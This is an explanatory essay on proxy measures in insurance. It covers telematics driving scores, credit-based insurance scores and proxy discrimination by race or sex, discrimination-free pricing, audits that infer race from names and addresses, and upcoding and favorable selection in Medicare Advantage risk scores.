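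The result is fairly robust. When Jin and Vasserman repeated the comparison between later periods, with no device in anyone's car, the two groups did not diverge further. They also counted only liability claims, which involve another party and so are harder to leave unreported than minor damage to the driver's own car. But the people who volunteered may be better than most at changing how they drive, so the effect would probably be smaller if everyone had to take part. The study also cannot separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that a device is recording.

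These drivers changed how they drove, but only while the device was in the car. A 7% discount on the average six-month premium of $632 is worth about $44. Walters had doubted that saving a few dollars would change anyone's driving.

### After the device came out

Jin and Vasserman used drivers' earlier speeding violations to test whether the drivers had learned lasting habits, and found no clear evidence that they had. The score was still useful, since drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next period. When they sorted the monitored drivers into fifths by score, later claims ranged from 60% below those of unmonitored drivers to 40% above. A few months of recorded driving had provided some of the information that Walters expected would take decades of accidents to gather.

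A score taken while a driver is being monitored can understate later risk, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a driver's usual expected claims are r, and the monitoring device reduces them by a share d while it is installed. The score reflects r(1 − d), but the insurer will pay for r once the device is removed. If d is 30% for everyone, the insurer can scale the estimates up, and the ranking of drivers is still correct.

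If d varies, the ranking can be wrong. For example, one driver might usually make 0.040 claims in six months and drive no differently with the device, while another usually makes 0.050 but cuts this to 0.030. The second driver earns the better discount, then returns to the usual rate and costs the insurer 25% more than the first. The second driver really did have fewer accidents during those six months, so this is not gaming. The proxy improved because the target did, but the proxy's value stayed on file after the target's improvement ended.

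Jin and Vasserman found no systematic variation in the effect between kinds of customer, but individuals may still differ. An insurer can protect itself by basing the discount for each score on the later claims of drivers with that score. The average price for each score will then be right, but the insurer still cannot distinguish a steady driver from one who drove more carefully while monitored.

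Leaving the device in permanently would largely solve this, since the insurer would be measuring the same driving that it insures. It might also preserve the benefit of safer driving during monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the program was worth $13.30 per driver per year to customers and insurers together, and that 64% of this came from that safer driving. However, they also estimate that the average customer would need a gain of $93 to accept monitoring, which covers effort and inconvenience as well as privacy. The insurer's claims of all kinds averaged $323 per driver in six months. If monitoring reduced all of them by 30%, it would save about $97, which is less than the $128 total of the $93 and the $35 for the device. Permanent monitoring could still be worthwhile for volunteers, because accidents also have costs that insurers never pay and volunteers probably mind monitoring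 less than the average customer does, but the case for imposing it on everyone is much weaker.

### Braking changed and mileage did not

Jin and Vasserman's claims data show that monitored drivers had fewer accidents, but not what they did differently. Soleymanian and colleagues had daily records of braking and mileage from a similar program. About 40,500 of an insurer's 135,540 new customers joined it between 2012 and 2014. The device beeped at every hard brake, and drivers could follow their scores in an app. After six months, they were braking hard 21% less often, but their daily mileage had not fallen.

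Soleymanian and colleagues suggest that braking is easier to change than mileage. A driver can respond to a beep by leaving more room, but driving fewer miles may mean finding another way to get to work. Scores rose most sharply in the second week, kept rising until about week 11, then levelled off and did not fall back while the device remained in the car. Drivers also improved more in states with higher premiums, where a percentage discount is worth more, so the beeps were probably not the only reason for the improvement.

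Average hard braking fell from 5.5 times a day to fewer than three, partly because some of the people who braked hardest had left the program, so the raw averages exaggerate how much individual drivers changed. About 35% of participants withdrew early, many of them just after the insurer updated their discount at 75 days. Soleymanian and colleagues therefore compared each driver's later driving with their first week. This may understate the change, since drivers could already have been more careful in that week, and the study has no data on how they drove before it.

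Younger drivers' scores improved the most. The average rose from 61.8 to 70.3 for drivers under 35, and from 65.7 to 66.4 for those over 65. An insurer would charge many of these young drivers less if it set prices by final score instead of age. Soleymanian and colleagues infer that the young participants had become safer, but the study measured scores and not accidents, so they may instead have been the quickest to learn how to raise their scores.

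The new score also did not correlate significantly with the insurer's conventional risk score, which used features such as age and past claims. Two uncorrelated proxies for the same target can both be useful if each measures a different part of it. Jin and Vasserman's results support this reading, because their monitoring score predicted claims even after they accounted for the conventional features.

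### Hard braking is still a proxy

Hard braking is a proxy for the claims an insurer pays. It is often a sign that a driver follows too closely or notices things too late, but careful drivers also brake hard to avoid a child who runs into the road. How often drivers brake hard also depends on the road. Hartwig and Gordon report that drivers in the densest areas do so about 10% more often than average, and those in the sparsest areas about 20% less often. They treat this as evidence that dense areas have riskier driving, but it could equally be that crowded streets make everyone brake hard more often.

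A nurse who works nights at a city hospital might keep to the speed limit and leave plenty of room, but still have to brake hard several times a week for cyclists and for cars pulling out. A device like the one in Jin and Vasserman's study would count both the braking and the night driving against the nurse. Someone who reads messages while driving on an empty country road might go for weeks without braking hard, and would get a better score from any program that did not detect phone use. The insurer may also charge the nurse twice for driving in the city, once based on the address and again based on the braking, unless it compares drivers with others on similar roads.

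Insurers can reduce this problem by combining several measurements. In Soleymanian and colleagues' data, women braked hard more often than men (5.6 times a day against 3.6 in the first week) but had better overall scores, presumably because of other measurements in the score. The insurer did not disclose the formula, so drivers could not see how much a single emergency stop would lower their scores.

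A driver can avoid the beep by leaving a longer gap, which is a real improvement. Rolling through a light that has just turned red also avoids it, but this is worse than most gaming because it protects the score by making the driving more dangerous. Claims fell during the program Jin and Vasserman studied, which suggests that harmful responses did not outweigh the good ones there.

### Privacy and the price of refusing

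Proxies that measure driving more directly also reveal more about the driver's life than age does. *Big brother in your car may make you a better driver* (UBC News, 2017), an article about research by Soleymanian and colleagues, raises the objection that people may not want others to know where they go or whether they are out late at night.

In the insurers' defence, customers choose to join and get something in return. In the program that Soleymanian and colleagues studied, the permanent discount averaged 12%, and nobody paid a surcharge for driving badly. InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings* describes a stronger defence, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* which argues that restrictions like California's lead to more deaths and that the social benefits of tracking far outweigh the loss of privacy. Jin and Vasserman's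 results give this some support. But if drivers are safer only while the device is in the car, permanent tracking would save the most lives, and it is also the most intrusive kind.

How voluntary a program is depends on what happens to people who refuse. If most safe drivers join, an insurer may suspect the rest of being dangerous and raise their premiums. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study did not do this. Jin and Vasserman calculate that its most profitable policy would have been a 22.1% discount for joining and a surcharge of only 2.7% for refusing, because a larger surcharge would have sent customers to competitors. But in the three states they modelled, no competitor offered monitoring until the second half of 2016. They expect that similar programs at competitors would have made little difference, because so few drivers took part. This would be less reassuring in a market where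 most drivers had accepted a device, since every insurer would then have reason to suspect the remaining drivers.

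## Credit scores, sex and race in insurance prices

An insurer can also learn something about drivers from how they pay their bills, without putting a device in the car. American car insurers began using credit histories in the mid-1990s. By 2007 every major company used them in some way, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. A *credit-based insurance score* condenses a person's credit history into one number. It typically reflects late payments and bankruptcies, how close the person is to their credit limits, recent applications for credit, and the age and type of their accounts. Insurers use the score to estimate how much a customer will claim, not whether the customer will pay the premium.

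A driver's age stands in for experience and judgement, but what a credit score stands in for is much less obvious. It might be carefulness, but it might also be income or race, and the law often forbids insurers to use race. A score that stood in for race could predict claims accurately and still be objectionable.

### What the scores predict

The FTC obtained records from five insurers, which together had 27% of the American car insurance market in 2000, and sorted their customers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, the insurers paid out nearly twice as much per year on the lowest-scoring tenth as on the highest-scoring tenth. When the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio fell to 1.7. Most of the difference came from the number of claims. The average claim was about the same size at every score, except under cover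 for theft and similar losses, where low scorers' claims were also larger.

A separate database of claims showed a similar pattern. But in the six months after the original data ended, the link was weaker for collisions and property damage, so scores may become less accurate as they age. Even a recent score leaves much unexplained. The lowest-scoring tenth made 12 collision claims per 100 cars per year, more than twice the rate of the highest-scoring tenth, but the vast majority of people with the lowest scores claimed nothing.

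### Care, income or readiness to claim

The explanation most favorable to insurers is that people who are careful enough to pay their bills on time also maintain their cars and leave a longer gap in traffic. The FTC cites research suggesting that people who take risks in one part of life tend to take them in others. It also describes an article that traces both financial and driving behavior to psychological and physiological traits, though the article had to combine studies of different groups of people. *Empirical Evidence on the Use of Credit Scoring for Predicting Insurance Losses* (Golden, Brockett and colleagues, 2016) also offers psychosocial and biochemical explanations.

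A second possibility is income. People with little money miss more payments, and they may also park on the street or have to drive to work at dangerous hours. A third is that people who are short of money are more willing to file a claim for damage, such as a dented door, that a richer driver may pay for without telling the insurer.

Readiness to claim is unlikely to be the full explanation, because low scorers also caused more claims for damage to other people's property, which are harder to leave unreported. But a driver with savings can sometimes settle privately, so this evidence doesn't rule that out. The FTC concluded in 2007 that it could not tell which explanation, if any, was right. It also listed reasons for a low score that have no apparent connection with driving, such as errors in the credit file or a lack of mainstream lenders nearby.

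The reason credit scores predict claims also determines whether paying off a credit card to raise the score counts as gaming or improvement. If the score predicts claims because it reflects a cautious temperament, paying off the card doesn't make the driver safer. But if it predicts claims because people without savings claim even for minor damage, a household that improves its finances may claim less.

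### Testing for income and race

Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2017), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, separate two complaints about credit scores. The first is *disparate impact*, meaning that poor or minority households pay more on average. The second is that the scores predict claims because they are a proxy for income or race. The second complaint can be true only if scores are correlated with income, but that correlation doesn't prove it, since the scores could still predict claims for another reason.

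The usual test for a proxy is to add the suspected trait to the statistical model. If a credit score predicts claims because it tracks income, it should lose much of its predictive power once the model includes income. Earlier studies had only neighborhood averages, which can be far from a particular household's income. Morris and colleagues had data on households that had bought both car and home insurance from one American company, so they could use each home's insured value as well as the census tract's median income to estimate income. They found that the scores did not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of car claims.

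This is good evidence against the income explanation, but it has gaps. House value is only a proxy for income, and a sample of people who insure their homes leaves out most renters, who may be the most likely to have money trouble.

The FTC ran a similar test for race. African Americans and Hispanics were much more likely than others to have low scores. When the FTC added scores to its model, average predicted claims rose by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and fell by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians. With controls for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC attributes the differences, about a tenth of the original increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics, to the scores acting as a proxy for race and ethnicity. Scores also predicted claims within each minority group, which they could not do if they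 were only a proxy for race.

The disparate impact was therefore much larger than the proxy effect, at least in these data, which are about 25 years old. This may be why the FTC found the disparity so hard to remove. It built scores with controls for race, scores from white customers' data alone, and scores that gave less weight to the items that differed most between groups. None of them both predicted claims well and narrowed the differences between groups.

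### Two meanings of proxy discrimination

A model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of American state legislators, defines *proxy discrimination* narrowly, as intentionally substituting a neutral factor for one such as race in order to discriminate. The definition covers an insurer that refuses a postcode because it wants no Black customers, but not one that uses credit scores because they predict claims, even if the scores are also a proxy for race.

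The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz (also an author of the income study) use the term more broadly. They say a neutral feature discriminates by proxy if it harms a protected group and is useful to the insurer partly because it is linked to membership of that group, even if the insurer does not intend or know this. The FTC's 1.1 percentage points would count as proxy discrimination under this definition.

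The broader sense is more useful for statistical models, because a model can substitute a proxy without anyone choosing it. If race predicts claims and the insurer deletes it from the data, a model fitted to predict claims will give extra weight to variables correlated with race. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that the problem could grow as insurers adopt models that other organisations have trained on outside data. Such a model summarises each case as a list of numbers, and protected traits may be easier to infer from those numbers than from the insurer's own records.

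### A price without the guess

Let Y be a driver's claims, X the features that the insurer may use and D the protected trait. An insurer that was free to use everything would charge E[Y | X, d], the expected claims of someone with features X and trait d. If it ignores D, its best prediction is

E[Y | X] = Σ_d E[Y | X, d] P(d | X).

The last term is the probability that someone with features X has trait d. The insurer may never have recorded D, but its price is still an average weighted by the best available guess at D. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, build on a formula from 2022 that removes the guess:

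discrimination-free price = Σ_d E[Y | X, d] P(d).

Everyone now gets the same weights, usually the shares of each group among all customers.

Suppose men cost an insurer $600 a year and women $400, half of drivers are men, and the type of vehicle has no effect of its own on cost. Pickups are a quarter of all vehicles. Men drive 80% of pickups and 40% of other vehicles.

| | Men's share of drivers | Price ignoring sex | Discrimination-free price |
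|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 80% | $560 | $500 |
| Other vehicle | 40% | $480 | $500 |

The $560 price for a pickup is 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $400. A woman who buys a pickup pays $80 more than a woman who buys a sedan, although she is no more likely to crash. The insurer charges her extra because most pickup drivers are men. With the corrected weights, both prices are 0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $400, or $500.

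The correction preserves real differences in risk. If pickups added $100 to the cost of insuring any driver, the insurer that ignored sex would charge $660 for a pickup and $480 for another vehicle, and the corrected prices would be $600 and $500. The gap would fall from $180 to $100, the true effect of the vehicle. Men would still pay $30 more than women on average because more of them drive pickups, so a price can be free of proxy discrimination and still have a disparate impact.

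Lindholm and colleagues applied this to about 165,000 policy-years of car insurance from an anonymous multinational insurer, which had recorded customers' ethnicity but did not use it in pricing. One ethnic group made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, and the other four made between 23 and 26. To measure proxy discrimination, they find the nearest price that is free of it and calculate how much of the variation in the actual price is left over:

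proxy discrimination = variance of (price − nearest price free of it) / variance of price.

This figure is 100% in the original pickup example because vehicle type has no effect of its own. It was 0.28% for the real prices that ignored ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues still consider the effect substantial because it fell mainly on drivers aged around 20 from the ethnic group with the most claims.

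Differences between the ethnic groups' average prices accounted for 6.4% of the variation in prices when the insurer ignored ethnicity, and 5.3% after the correction. As in the FTC's data, most of the disparity came from something other than the guess about ethnicity.

### What the correction costs

The insurer cannot calculate the corrected price without data on D. To learn that pickups have no effect of their own, it must compare men in pickups with men in other vehicles, and do the same for women. Most insurers can find out a customer's sex, but American insurers seldom know their customers' race. A rule meant to stop insurers from using race can therefore also stop them from finding out whether they use it by accident.

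The corrected prices may also fail to cover the claims. If pickups added $100 to men's costs and nothing to women's, the corrected price would be $550 for a pickup and $500 for other vehicles, or $512.50 on average. Actual claims would average $520, so the insurer would have to add $7.50 to every policy or find the money elsewhere.

Another objection is that the correction can increase *cross-subsidies*, in which some customers pay more than they cost so that others can pay less. In the original example, where vehicle type has no effect, women cost $400 each. They pay $488 on average when the insurer ignores sex, because only one woman in ten drives a pickup. The correction is meant to remedy sex discrimination, but it raises the average woman's price by $12, to $500, and lowers the average man's by $12, because vehicle type had roughly separated low-cost women from high-cost men.

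Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, show that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. An insurer that charges everyone exactly the price that matches their risk can make the mix of protected groups in its price classes similar only up to a limit. To go beyond that limit, it must charge some people more or less than their risk implies. The pickup example is an extreme case, because exact prices would require one class for men and another for women. An insurer can shift money between classes to even out the average effect on each group, but this can push individual prices still further from individual costs.

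Whether the extra subsidy is a fault depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to lower women's average premium, the correction is counterproductive here. If the aim is to stop insurers from charging a woman more because her data resemble a man's, the correction achieves it, and the woman with the pickup saves $60. The second aim seems closer to the ordinary meaning of discrimination. But if only one insurer adopted the correction, it would lose women with sedans to a competitor that still charged them $480, so such a correction probably has to be compulsory for all insurers.

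The correction also leaves the recorded costs unchanged, so it would not have fixed a health-care algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because spending understated their needs.

### The Test-Achats ruling

European law once allowed governments to let insurers charge men and women different prices if statistics supported the difference. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exemption in a case brought by the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats. Since the ruling took effect in December 2012, insurers have had to charge the same premium to two people who differ only in sex.

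The ruling did not settle what insurers may use instead. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) cites official EU guidelines that still permit true risk factors that are correlated with sex. The paper concludes that insurers may keep using proxies for sex, even where this causes indirect discrimination.

That inference may go too far. If driving a pickup has no effect on claims, it is not a true risk factor, and a strict reading of the guidelines would exclude it. But an insurer that never looks at sex will see only that pickup drivers claim more, and will have no reason to doubt that the vehicle is the cause. It can discover the mistake only by analysing its claims by sex, which it is no longer allowed to use in setting prices.

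### Colorado and New York

Most American states regulate the use of credit scores in car and home insurance, and a few ban it. A broader Colorado law, Senate Bill 21-169 of 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates against protected groups, and requires them to test their systems. Outside data includes credit scores and shopping patterns. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that the current rules also name telematics, the recorded driving data that some insurers use.

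Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 sets rules for how insurers govern and document their models. It originally applied to life insurers, and in August 2025 the state extended it to car and health insurers, with full compliance due by July 2026. But the state has not settled how insurers should test for discrimination. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes a 2023 draft of testing rules for life insurance. Under the draft, insurers would infer each applicant's race from name and address, then check whether approvals or premiums differed by inferred race after controlling for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and amount of cover. If a difference was statistically significant and large enough, the insurer would have to look for the variables responsible.

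Life insurers found the draft too rigid, and in June 2024 their trade association proposed an alternative that gave them more choice of controls. The alternative would also look only for disparities that the insurer's own model did not account for. This is a much weaker test, since a model that discriminated by proxy would account for the disparity the test was meant to find.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* told life insurers what to report while the state had no testing rule. Colorado reissued it in June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, car and health insurers do not have to describe their testing in annual reports until Colorado adopts testing rules.

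New York has relied on guidance. In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, its Department of Financial Services said it expects insurers to show that their variables do not "serve as a proxy for any protected classes" in a way that could lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination. The letter does not prescribe a statistical method. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) suggests adding the protected trait to the pricing model and checking whether the effects of the other variables change, which is essentially what the FTC did with credit scores. A simpler check is whether the permitted variables can predict the protected trait, but this can only show that proxy discrimination is possible, not how much there is.

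Adding race to a model requires data on race. Under the New York letter, insurers are not expected to collect this data and may infer race using accepted statistical methods.

### Guessing race from a name and address

The method in Colorado's draft is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It combines census data on surnames with data on first names and places. The probability that a person belongs to racial group r is proportional to

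P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(place | r).

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, names have nothing to do with where people live. This is false when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

Xin and colleagues tested the method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance quote for their age, sex and ZIP code. The quotes were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they could differ by race only because racial groups differ in age, sex and address. The method put 81% of voters in the right group, but 22% of the voters it labelled Black had reported being white, and it labelled 32% of Black voters white.

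By self-reported race, the average quote was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Suppose the audit's only error were putting some people in the wrong group. The many white voters labelled Black would lower that group's average to $2.08 above that of self-reported white voters, and the many Black voters labelled white would raise the white group's average by $0.37. The audit would then measure a gap of $1.71 and miss more than a third of the disparity.

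When Xin and colleagues compared the actual quotes by inferred race, however, they got a gap of $3.42, nearly 30% too large. The errors are related to price because BIFSG tends to assign people to whichever group predominates in their neighborhood, and neighborhood also affects the price. It may count a white voter in a mostly Black ZIP code with high premiums as Black, and a Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code with low premiums as white. Both mistakes widen the apparent gap. After controls for age, sex and neighborhood income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still too large, at $2.27 compared with an actual gap of $1.74. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the raw gaps by inferred race were too small.

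These are average advertised prices for one state, not what people paid, so the size of the distortion may differ in an insurer's own data. The mechanism probably still applies, at least wherever address affects both the price and the guess about race. An audit with a fixed threshold, like the one in Colorado's draft, could then clear an insurer that has a real disparity and make another investigate a disparity that is largely an artefact.

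Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They also point to a British proposal for trusted intermediaries, which would hold people's self-reported race and run the comparison without revealing anyone's race to the insurer.

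## Diagnosis codes as a measure of sickness in Medicare Advantage

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer gains by manipulating the proxy, whereas in car insurance the customer usually does. The US government pays insurers more for sicker customers and relies on the insurers to report who is sick. Medicare is the government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, the government instead pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person to provide at least the same benefits. By 2025, 55% of eligible people had chosen a private plan. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projects that the government will pay these plans $615 billion in 2026.

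The target is the expected cost of a person's care. The proxy is a *risk score*, built mostly from the diagnoses on the person's record.

### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

The government pays an insurer

payment = base rate × risk score

for each person it covers. The base rate depends on the insurer's own bid and on a ceiling for the county, which the law ties to local spending in traditional Medicare. A score of 1 means that the person should cost as much as the average person in traditional Medicare.

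The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates the scores with a statistical model. The model predicts a person's spending from age, sex, a few other facts such as disability, and the previous year's diagnoses, sorted into groups of conditions that cost about the same to treat. CMS fits the model to the claims of people in traditional Medicare and then applies it to people in private plans. The model's label is traditional Medicare's spending, which is itself a proxy for the care people needed.

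A single diagnosis can raise Medicare's payment to an insurer by thousands of dollars. In an example from MedPAC, an insurer received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, or $11,630 if his record also showed vascular disease. Doctors in traditional Medicare, by contrast, have little reason to record a condition they are not treating, since Medicare mostly pays them for procedures.

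### Two ways to widen the margin

An insurer's margin on one person is the payment minus the cost of care. Let B be the base rate, s the person's score and c what the insurer spends. Let s₀ be the score that the same person would have in traditional Medicare, and c₀ the expected cost of the person's care there. Then

margin = Bs − c = B(s − s₀) + (Bs₀ − c₀) + (c₀ − c).

The last term is the insurer's savings from providing care more cheaply, which the government hoped to encourage. An insurer can also widen its margin through the first term, by recording more diagnoses, or through the second, by enrolling people who cost less than their scores predict.

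Suppose the base rate is $12,000 a year and a woman with a score of 1 costs $12,000 a year to treat, so the insurer breaks even. If the insurer finds another diagnosis in her file that adds 0.15 to her score, it receives $13,800 and earns $1,800 without treating her any differently. Raising the score this way is called *upcoding* or, more neutrally, *coding intensity*.

Suppose two men each have a score of 1, but one will cost $9,000 and the other $15,000. An insurer that enrolls both breaks even. An insurer that attracts only the first earns $3,000, and the government pays $12,000 for someone who would have cost it $9,000 in traditional Medicare. Economists call this *favorable selection*, and it can happen even when both men's diagnoses are reported honestly.

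Insurers have to accept everyone in their area who applies, so they can select customers only indirectly, such as through advertising or the benefits they offer. Selection can also happen without any effort by the insurer. For example, people who see doctors often for reasons mostly unrelated to their health may avoid a plan that restricts which doctors they can see.

### Why a better formula can leave more room for selection

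Until 2000, the score used little more than demographics and explained about 1% of the variation in people's spending. Insurers could profit by attracting healthy people. In 2004 Medicare introduced a formula with 70 groups of conditions, which explained 11%. Brown, Duggan and colleagues argue in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* that this improvement did not reduce overpayment, because it changed which people were profitable.

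Their argument depends on costs varying more among people with high scores. An insurer received about $3,500 for a person with a score of 0.5, so it could never make more than that on them. If it avoided only the costliest tenth of people with a score of 2, it would be overpaid by an average of more than $5,000 for each of the rest. The formula also missed much of what insurers could predict about spending, since earlier research suggests that they can predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation.

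Brown and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of people. The government pays the average cost of all three before the reform, and the average cost of people with the same diagnosis afterwards.

| | Cost of care | Payment before | Overpayment before | Payment after | Overpayment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
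| Cancer, having chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | −5 | 9.5 | −3.5 |

Suppose an insurer spends 1 to attract a healthy person and 2 to attract a particular type of cancer patient, such as one in remission. Before the reform, it pursues healthy people and makes a profit of 2. Afterwards, it pursues people in remission and makes 1.5. The overpayment rises from 3 to 3.5, but the insurer earns less because these patients cost more to attract. If the two types of cancer patient cost 7 and 12 to cover instead of 6 and 13, the overpayment falls to 2.5. Whether a better formula saves money therefore depends on how widely costs vary among people with the same score.

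Brown and colleagues used a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare enrollees a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their claims. They compared people who were about to switch to a private plan with people who stayed in traditional Medicare. Before 2004, switchers cost $2,847 a year less than stayers, and this gap hardly changed after 2004. But switchers' risk scores rose by about 0.1 relative to stayers', closing a third of the gap in scores. The plans were attracting people who looked sicker on paper but were about as cheap as before, so switchers had become over $1,200 cheaper relative to their scores.

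One group of conditions combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 less per year to treat than prostate cancer. After the reform, women in this group, but not men, became more likely to join private plans.

The main estimate is that overpayment rose by $736 to $988 per person per year, the lower figure being about 9% of average spending. Most of the increase, at least $419, came from Medicare raising its base rates around the same time, partly to cushion insurers against the reform. Selection accounts for $317, or about 4% of average spending. This figure is indirect because private plans did not report their costs. Brown and colleagues instead used deaths as a proxy and found that people in private plans had become less likely to die than others with the same score.

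### Did selection rise or fall?

*How Much Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (Newhouse, 2015) reaches the opposite conclusion. Using a much larger data set for 2001 to 2010, it finds that Medicare's policy changes markedly reduced favorable selection.

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues' data end in 2006, when the new formula still determined only 75% of the score. From 2007 to 2009, the government paid plans 13% to 14% more than traditional Medicare would have cost, even before accounting for any selection. Brown and colleagues predict that insurers will become less choosy when payments are this generous. In their example, if the government adds 20% to every payment, an insurer makes 3.4 by seeking out a person in remission but 4.8 by accepting one person of each type and spending nothing to find them. Enrollment in private plans did grow by 63%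 between 2006 and 2010.

Timing can't fully explain the studies' different results, because both cover 2001 to 2006. For those years the larger data set deserves more weight, since Brown and colleagues' survey included only about 1,500 switches to private plans. The mechanism they propose could still be right even if its net effect was small or temporary.

More recent evidence suggests that selection either persisted or returned. According to *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, research from the early to mid-2000s suggested that the new formula had largely solved the problem, but growing enrollment later prompted researchers to look again. MedPAC estimates that selection raised payments by 9% to 11% in every year from 2015 to 2023.

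### Detecting extra codes from county averages

Upcoding is hard to measure directly because people in private plans may really be healthier or sicker than people in traditional Medicare. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) avoid this problem by averaging risk scores across everyone in a county, whichever program they are in. If a healthy person moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the average score in each program may change, but the county's average should not. If the county's average rises as private plans gain customers, the plans are probably recording more diagnoses for the same people.

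Suppose a county's average score would be 1 if everyone were in traditional Medicare, and private plans record scores 6% higher. If a fifth of the county's people are in private plans and are in average health, the county's average is 1.012. If the share doubles to two-fifths, the average rises to 1.024. The method would go wrong if people's health worsened in the same places and at the same time as private plans grew.

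Geruso and Layton found that scores rose with the private plans' market share. According to MedPAC's summary of their results, a person's score grew about 6% faster in the first year in a private plan than it would have in traditional Medicare, and about 2% faster in the second. The effect also varied by insurer. UT News (2015), reporting on an earlier version, gives a range of 6% to 16%, with the highest scores at insurers owned by physicians. A company that owns both the plan and the practice can organise the recording of more diagnoses without having to persuade independent doctors.

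A more recent working paper that MedPAC cites followed doctors who joined practices owned by large companies. The scores of their patients in private plans were 25% higher after two years and 35% higher after five. The patients did not use more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

### Fraud and fuller records

Upcoding can mean either fraud or thorough record-keeping. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, points out that recording an illness the patient never had is fraud, but that Medicare allows insurers to record additional real conditions and pays them more for doing so. An insurer that finds a genuine case of heart failure in an old file and reports it breaks no rule and makes the patient's record more accurate.

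An accurate record can lead to an overpayment because the government has calibrated the formula on traditional Medicare, where many diagnoses go unrecorded. Suppose 100 people cost $10,000 each, plus another $2,000 for each of the 20 who have vascular disease. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the disease in only ten of the 20. The formula counts the other ten as people without the disease, so it predicts $10,222 for everyone without the diagnosis and $12,000 for those with it. If doctors in a private plan also record ten cases, the plan receives $1,040,000, exactly what these people cost. If they record all 20, it receives $1,057,778. Every diagnosis is true, but the plan is collecting twice for the ten extra patients, because the formula had already spread their additional costs over everyone without the diagnosis.

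This is gaming by the definition used for the insurance applicants who hid a warning sign, because the proxy changes and the patients are no sicker. But "gaming" suggests dishonesty, and there may be none here. All 20 codes would pass an audit that checks diagnoses against medical records.

No one knows how much upcoding is fraud. Federal inspectors checked diagnoses they considered high-risk in at least 30 contracts and found that medical records did not support 70% of them. For one kind of stroke code, the figure was 96%, usually because the patient had had a stroke in the past and should have been given the code for a history of stroke, which brings no extra payment. Because the inspectors chose codes they already suspected, these figures are a poor guide to the error rate among all diagnoses. Medicare's own audits could give a better estimate if they sampled all enrollees at random, as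 many life insurers do with customers when they check their programs, but recent audits concentrate on people whose scores seem most likely to fall. In September 2025 a federal court struck down the rule that would have let Medicare apply the error rate in a sample to a whole contract, and the government appealed.

One study cited by MedPAC used laboratory test results and medical records, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. But in the data that determine payment, private plans report obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. This is strong evidence that the gap in these diagnoses comes from differences in recording, not in health. It doesn't show which records are wrong, because doctors in traditional Medicare often leave obesity off a claim.

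### MedPAC's estimate for 2026

MedPAC projects that private plans will cost the government 14% more in 2026 than traditional Medicare would spend on the same people, a difference of $76 billion. Selection adds $57 billion and coding adds $22 billion. Without either, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

To estimate selection, MedPAC compares what people spent in traditional Medicare before switching to a private plan with what their scores predicted. It then adjusts for how the gap changes over time and extends the result to other members. It estimates that in 2023, members would have spent 91% of the predicted amount if they had been in traditional Medicare, so selection raised payments by 100/91 − 1, or about 10%. To estimate coding, MedPAC assumes that people in the two programs are equally sick if they match on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility (a sign of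 low income) and whether they live in a nursing home. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding.

Critics have objected to several of these steps, including the use of spending projections that cover people who have only Medicare's hospital insurance. Joining a private plan requires Medicare's medical insurance as well. In 2023, leaving out people with only hospital insurance raised average spending in traditional Medicare by about 6% before other adjustments, which would make private plans look less expensive by comparison. MedPAC recalculated its results for 2016 to 2023 using only people with both kinds of insurance. After the other adjustments, the new results differed from the originals by no more than one percentage point, except in the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021.

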